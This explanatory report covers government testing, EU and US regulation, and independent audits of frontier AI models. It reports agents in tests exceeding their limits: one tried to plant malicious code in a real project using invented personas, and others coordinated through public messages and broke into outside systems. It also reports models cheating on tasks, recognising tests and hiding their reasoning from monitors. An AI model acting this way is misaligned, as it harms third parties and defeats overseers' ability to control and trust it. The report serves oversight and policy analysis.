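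In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says some actions had limited effects outside the test.

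The unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere, because some agents built on what earlier agents had left behind and most of the actions were part of a single line of activity.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch such a test as it ran. Anthropic took much longer, about three months, to notice some of its own incidents. AISI announced its incident on 4 August, according to Axios.

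Part of the cause was how AISI had set up the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, as Anthropic stressed in the statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. It is also unclear what they believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent judged GitHub, the site hosting the project, to be probably real, yet apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

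Testing a model's most dangerous abilities can create risks that ordinary use does not. AISI combined one of the most capable models available with open internet access and reduced safeguards, a combination no ordinary customer gets. The people at risk had not agreed to take part. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people instead of a technical barrier.

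AISI also had some warning. In April it reported that an OpenClaw agent in a test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators. AISI says it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI has since promised several changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and AISI is building finer controls over what agents can reach. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also began searching its past tests for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR. By 1 October it had made some of the security changes but had not finished the work.

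These controls make tests less realistic, because limiting an agent's freedom also limits what the test can show about how an attacker could use it. Simulation may be a reasonable compromise. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind in simulations, where no real maintainer had to catch them, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

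### The American arrangements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

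President Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. According to TechTarget, the draft would reportedly have given the government 90 days with a new model. The order Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days.

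Under the order, officials develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

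Thirty days is enough for AISI's automated tests and probably for the first round of specialist work, but it may be too short for the most thorough tests, especially if testers find something worrying halfway through. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology would not necessarily qualify.

CAISI has no leading role in this scheme. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and they only have to consult NIST. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. That month the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about these reports and praised CAISI's public comparisons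 of American and Chinese models, which had included research on security weaknesses. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later, so the instruction to stop publishing, if real, did not cover everything.

The administration soon went further than voluntary testing. In mid-June Anthropic disabled its new model Fable 5 after a White House directive. According to a reporter in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, officials feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the directive as a ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with a new safety filter.

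On 25 June, news broke that the administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI would have found it hard to treat this as an ordinary request.

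The White House finished the detailed framework on 3 August and decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. They asked to be able to compare versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry that companies that aren't taking part may hesitate to volunteer for a process they know so little about.

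It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since an owner who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the review. There is less reason to keep the rules secret. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether testers have enough time, who sees the results, or what happens when a model does badly.

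The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but it could catch mistakes that nobody outside the government can now see.

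### How much a government test is worth

Government testers know things that owners can't easily learn, such as which methods hostile states use and which biological information is most dangerous. Like other outsiders, they can also compare competing companies' models, which is how AISI learned that protection varied between models.

Owners do not pay AISI or CAISI, so they cannot threaten to hire a more lenient tester, but they can stop sharing their models. CAISI is also supposed to be the industry's partner, and may be reluctant to annoy the companies it relies on for access. This conflict of interest is milder than the one an auditor's fee would create.

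Neither body can make a company act on its findings. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI released the model. In the United States, the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in June came from the White House, which does not appear to have published any test results to justify it. Giving testers a veto might not be better while their methods are so unsettled, because a mistaken test could keep a safe model off the market.

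AISI found in 2026 that letting an agent use more computing power changes how capable it appears and how difficult a task it can solve. Two institutes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because one stopped its tests sooner. Cheating can also distort the results, since an agent that finds the answer by a forbidden method has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure. An international network of government institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices, but it has not yet settled on a standard method.

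A government test also covers only the model and its safeguards, so the bank still has to test its own payment tool and permissions.

Politics can also interrupt the testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them, on the grounds that both companies were American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (Kommersant, 2026, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*). The White House's request may not have been the only cause, because this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

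The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's tests appeared again in Anthropic's November system card. The interruption was short, but AISI had no legal right of access to the models and could only wait for the administration to change its position.

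## What can regulators demand?

Unlike AISI, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has a legal right of access to AI models under the AI Act. The Act became law in August 2024, and the Commission enforces much of it through its AI Office.

The Act regulates some AI systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing whom to hire. It regulates general-purpose models, such as the one behind the bank's assistant, whatever customers use them for.

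### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that built it, has to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, explains when the provider can do this assessment alone and when it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) changed the rules for products and postponed all the start dates.

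| Type of system | Who assesses it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in seven other areas, including hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, sometimes the manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |

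Most providers on the list will therefore assess themselves. The bank's payment assistant is probably not high-risk. It would become high-risk if the bank also used it to decide which customers could have a loan, but the bank could still do the assessment itself. The bank would also have a better claim on the AI company's help, because a supplier of a model for a high-risk system has to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. A small lender could use this rule to get answers that it would not get from a questionnaire.

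The standards are late, which is one reason for the postponement. If they are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it has to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

A system already on the market when the rules start can stay there without any assessment as long as its design does not change significantly. A company could therefore sell a weak hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it. After the rules start, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. In most cases, the provider will be the first to decide whether replacing the underlying model is a substantial modification.

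### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

If the Commission suspects that the AI company behind the bank's assistant tested its latest model badly, it can demand the company's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the company has complied. If that isn't enough, the Commission can itself evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

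*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when evaluating a model, ask for its weights, its source code and the servers that host it, and for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity.

The regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether a candidate for independent expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether it has had a contract with any such company in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. The company under evaluation can object to the Commission's choice but can't veto it.

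If the Commission finds a problem, it can order the company to fix it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

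Refusing a request for information or obstructing an evaluation is an offence in itself, a lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web, so a company can be fined even if its model is safe. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

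The AI Office has further powers over products that an owner builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. It can enter the owner's premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. But its power of entry is limited to the EU, and the leading American companies do most of their work elsewhere, so demands for information will probably matter more than inspections. The bank's assistant falls under a national authority instead, because the bank did not build the model.

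### When an owner must use outside evaluators

The Act does not explicitly require owners to hire outsiders to test their models. The closest rule is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

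Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and adequate security of their own. Signatories must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test conversations without permission.

An owner can go without an outside evaluator if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has been through the full assessment, or if the owner has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The first exception should seldom cover a company's most capable new model, because new abilities usually bring new risks, but the owner makes the comparison. For the second, the code suggests starting the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. An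 owner that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, because without it the shortage could block a safe release. However, it gives owners little reason to help the supply grow. An owner that offered poor terms might attract no evaluators and then release its model anyway. The Commission could discourage this by asking to see the owner's call for evaluators and the replies.

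The code also covers research after release. Signatories give some independent evaluators free access to their models and promise not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find. The owner can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This is better protection than most testers have elsewhere, but the owner chooses who qualifies.

If a company signs the code, the Commission can still find that it broke the Act's rules. The amending law of July 2026 describes such codes as having limited legal effect.

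### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers is the incidents of summer 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

By early September, the European Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests went to selected developers, whom the Commission did not name, and covered security, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers had not received a request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

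The recipients became clearer in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found these insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen said the Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

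On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission had asked whether the break-ins affected any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

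The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep their tests contained, so it would be hard to call their accidents real-world tests.

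The Commission has a better argument under the Act's requirement that developers of the most advanced models assess risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the break-in is evidence that the company had assessed its risks badly, rather than the offence itself.

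The answer may also differ by model. The case for the exemption looks strong for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The exact date each model went on sale in the EU could matter a great deal.

The exemption has a sensible purpose. Without it, a university group might have to prepare a risk assessment before every experiment. But owners run their most dangerous tests before release, and an agent that breaks into someone's server does the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. According to MLex, some lawmakers and legal experts wonder whether the EU should update the law to cover models still in testing.

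### California and New York

American states have mostly asked for disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Both laws place their main duties on developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

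| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Its safety framework and related information |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
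| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 requires a company to explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that they were barely involved, though it might find that embarrassing.

California has twice come close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year. An early draft of SB 53 contained a similar duty starting in 2030, but legislators removed it, so neither bill penalises a company just for failing to hire an auditor. Six AI companies promised at the White House in 2026 to hire outside auditors, but that promise is voluntary.

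California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI might still have had to report the breach under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that part applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could easily argue that it did not in this case.

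The EU's code is stricter here. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with their model, even if no one is injured. This rule is more useful to a customer like the bank, because most of the security failures it worries about would cost money without hurting anyone.

California keeps companies' individual incident reports confidential and publishes only an anonymised summary once a year. The summary will come too late to help customers respond to an incident, for example by lowering a payment limit.

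### China's tests before launch

Under interim rules from 2023, China requires a company to carry out a security assessment before it opens a generative AI service to the public, if the service can influence public opinion. The company must also file the service with the government. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates what people can say online, oversees this process.

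The company tests the service or hires someone to do it. The tests originally followed *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from a national standards committee. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. People check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of these. The company uses a third set to check that the model does not refuse too many harmless questions.

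The company sends its results to the CAC's office in its province. Officials there can run their own tests before they pass the application to the national office. If a company builds an app on a model that has already been through this process, it usually needs only a simpler local registration.

Chinese authorities publish the names of approved services and the companies behind them, and each service has to display its filing number. The national list had 346 services by the end of March 2025. The public does not see the test results, so customers can find out that a service passed but not whether it passed easily.

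The word "security" is also misleading here. Many of the 31 risks concern what a model says, including political content, discrimination and insults, and none is the hijacking of an agent. A service could give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions and still pass. That might be tolerable for rude answers but not for unauthorised payments. China has shown that a state can make hundreds of services take a test before launch. Neither the EU nor the American states require this of general-purpose models. But China's test was designed for a different problem from the bank's.

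### What legal power adds, and who is there to use it

The clearest benefit of legal power is that an owner cannot quietly refuse access. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026, according to The Next Web. AISI had already published its results by then. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, during the wait, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. The approaching deadline may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, though this is hard to prove.

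A regulator can also choose what to look at. OpenAI selected the week that METR and Redwood studied after the Hugging Face breach, but the Commission could demand the records from May and June as well. OpenAI would risk a fine if it gave misleading answers.

However, regulators need staff who can understand the records. Before the new powers began, Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of those in the safety unit had technical backgrounds. Forty people is a good-sized team for testing one model, but they also have to read companies' documents, follow incidents and prepare cases that will hold up in court, for every developer that sells an advanced model in the EU.

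The Office can get help from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. But most of its members have jobs at universities or elsewhere and cannot spend months on one company's logs. The specialists who could do so have often worked for the owners recently, and the Commission has to weigh that against them when it judges their independence.

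National authorities may be in a worse position. They are responsible for the bank's assistant and most other systems that businesses build on somebody else's model. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because of delays in setting up these authorities, and in August 2026 the Commission was still reminding member states to appoint and fund them properly. The amending law says that the AI Office should have adequate resources, but it leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

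Using these powers also has drawbacks. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, so a large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could start a trade dispute. A fine could also make companies less open. Anthropic reported its break-ins voluntarily, and its lawyers might advise against doing so again if the report became the main evidence in a case against it. The Commission could reduce this risk by lowering fines for companies that promptly disclose an incident and punishing those that hide one much more heavily.

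## How does an independent audit of an AI company work?

Unlike the European Commission, a hired auditor cannot order an AI company to open its records, so what it can find out depends on how it and the company set up the audit. Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for setting up such audits in January 2026. Much of the plan describes audits that nobody had yet carried out, though a few outside reviews have come close to its simplest form.

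### The stages of an audit

Suppose the AI company behind the bank's assistant hires an auditor. The two first agree on a scope, which sets out the risks and the parts of the company that the auditor will examine. If the scope covers the model but not the servers that store its weights, a favourable report is no evidence that the weights are safe from theft. The report should therefore list what the auditor left out and why. The auditor should also be free to widen the scope later, because some problems only appear once the work has begun.

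Next the auditor needs criteria to judge the company against, which can come from the law, industry standards or the company's own promises. For example, an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise that no model would go on sale until red teamers had spent 100 hours trying to break its safeguards. If the company's safety policy only promises "extensive testing", the auditor has to decide what counts as extensive. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet written a detailed set of criteria that the whole field accepts. They want auditors to fix their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, as AISI does with its tests.

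The contract also specifies which systems, records and staff the auditor can access. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could pass the audit by hiding evidence of problems.

The auditor then gathers evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether it gets the same results, and runs its own attacks on the model. It also checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. It interviews staff to help find out whether people follow the written rules. For example, the policy may let the safety team delay a release, and an engineer will know whether that has ever happened. Few audit firms have experts in biology, server security and corporate governance, so a lead auditor would probably hire specialists and take responsibility for their work.

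The company reads a draft of the report before the auditor finishes. It can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to the provisional conclusions. This is fair because auditors make mistakes too, but it also gives the company a chance to persuade the auditor to drop an awkward finding. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them, and sending unresolved disputes to an arbitrator.

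The final report gives the auditor's conclusion, the reasoning behind it, any reservations, how much confidence readers should have in the conclusion, and what the company should fix. The company's board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The report also lists the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as a particular model version and filter, so that a later change can trigger a new check.

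### Why audit the whole company?

Auditing only the model the bank rents would be cheaper and quicker, but Brundage and colleagues argue that such an audit can be right about the model and still give a badly wrong impression of the AI company.

AI companies have many models at any time, including research models, previews for partners and versions with fewer safeguards for particular customers. An auditor who examines only the best-known product may find it well controlled and never see a riskier one. A company can also protect its public service well while leaving its training servers or stored weights exposed.

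They therefore want auditors to examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance together. Auditors should check what the hardware is used for, because computing power that nobody can account for might mean an undisclosed training run. They should also check who decides on a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff feel able to object.

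The Hugging Face breach supports their case. An audit of ChatGPT could have been accurate and still missed the unreleased model that did most of the damage. No amount of testing that model would have revealed that on-call staff were likely to let it continue after an alert.

An auditor who has to cover the whole company may examine each part too briefly. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may concentrate on one area, as long as the report explains how that area relates to the rest. Their plan leaves out businesses like the bank, which build on someone else's model. They think an audit of such a business can be fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model.

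### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor.

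**AAL-1 provides limited assurance.** The auditor examines one system. It can send requests to several versions of the model, read the model's chain of thought and switch some filters on and off. It also reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. It has to trust the company on most other matters, including whether staff do what the documents describe and whether the company has other models it hasn't mentioned. A typical conclusion, useful but limited to that system and the testing period, would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

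At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditor now has grey-box access to several important systems. It sees samples of training and test logs, records of past incidents and release decisions, and accounts of how the company used its computing power. It also interviews people across the company and reproduces some of the company's own tests. This should catch sloppy work, cherry-picked results, and written rules that the company doesn't follow. The auditor still assumes the samples are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving it. It might conclude that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model.

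At **AAL-3, high assurance**, the auditors can examine anything. They have white-box access to every model, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and monitor its systems continuously over several years. Someone other than the company has to fund the audit. The auditors could then state that they had not missed any training run above an agreed size. They would still have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

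At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditors assume that the company may be cheating and has plenty of money to do so. Several independently chosen teams make surprise inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking an agreement on AI between the United States and China. An evasion method that nobody anticipated could still succeed.

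| Level | Length | Rough cost | When it might be possible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with large investments |

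Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. Even if the true costs were ten times higher, the largest AI companies could easily afford them. Finding enough qualified auditors is likely to be harder.

The upper two levels could not yet be achieved because an auditor at those levels must know that it has seen everything that matters. Checking a document is much easier than proving that no other document exists. Someone can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick, and either could invalidate the auditor's conclusion. To rule this out, auditors would need logs that nobody can secretly alter and a reliable account of what every chip was doing. They would also have to monitor the company continuously without creating a new way for secrets to leak. Parts of this technology existed, but nobody had made them work together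 across a leading AI company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The events of summer 2026 are a good argument for the second recommendation. An AAL-1 auditor at OpenAI in June would probably have examined a product and heard nothing about agents leaving each other messages. An AAL-2 auditor with access to incident records and a sample of test logs would have had a reasonable chance of discovering those messages.

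### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of later models or planting hidden weaknesses in code. The report concluded that the risk of this leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic asked METR to check the argument. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them work at METR, so they are not neutral, but AAL-1 is the lowest level on their scale.

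METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review that took about ten weeks. METR read the full report, including the passages Anthropic would remove before publication, along with a critique by Anthropic's own staff and some of the data behind the tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. METR did not run new tests on the model for the review, though it had tested Anthropic's models before.

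The most useful discovery came from the checklist, where Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. There is no sign that Anthropic had tried to mislead anyone. It had made a mistake about its own training and found it only after an outsider asked.

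METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but disagreed with some of its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that some harmful reasoning might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down, and that the model might also recognise a test without writing that down and behave better than usual. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, mainly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others.

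The review had limits. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited staff to volunteer, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That person's account was consistent with the checklist, which is mildly reassuring at best. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, to protect confidential information. METR reports that this led to no changes.

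The review's scope also limits its usefulness to a customer like the bank. The review covered catastrophic sabotage by the model, and a model could pass easily but still be vulnerable to a hostile message that makes it send someone's savings abroad.

### Outside reviews in 2026

METR reviewed another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February and March 2026. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was more critical of the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's evidence that the model could not do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic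 followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR also had doubts about the tests of the model's behaviour, because the model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial. METR had itself caught Opus 4.6 cheating on tasks in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had tested the two slightly differently. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of its coding agent instead of about 10%.

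The timing made the review less useful as a safety check. In a summary published on 12 March, METR (2026) admits that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. That reasoning is sensible in this case, but a company cannot use a review that relies on it to decide whether to release a model.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. METR says it accepted this because the process was still a pilot, and that it wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details. The veto was made less dangerous by METR's freedom to say publicly that a review was under way, since people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR published its assessments of both the original report and Anthropic's revised version, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed. It did the same in May, when it reviewed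 Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates research, according to METR (2026).

In the autumn, after METR's short investigation of the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, arrangements for outside evaluation became more permanent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Outsiders who work inside a company for months can ask about things that nobody thought to put in a report. The access looks deep enough for an AAL-2 audit, but whether METR carries one out will depend on what it examines and how much it relies on the company's own claims. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, and that doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

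### The AI Evaluator Forum's standards

Until recently, each evaluator negotiated its own contract, usually in secret. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, is trying to agree on common terms. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

The Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Brundage and colleagues describe several of its conditions. An evaluator's pay must not depend on what it finds, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. It must be free to choose its methods and decide what counts as success or failure. The standard also covers what to disclose about an evaluation, such as who did it, how limited their access was and what they could not publish. METR disclosed most of this in its 2025 review, so outsiders can judge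 how much weight to give the review.

In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. It asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. It also asks that each evaluator have full control over its report and no other significant business with the company. Anthropic uses more than one evaluator, as the Forum advises. One of them, Accenture, is a large consulting firm, so whether it meets the condition on other business depends on what else it does with Anthropic.

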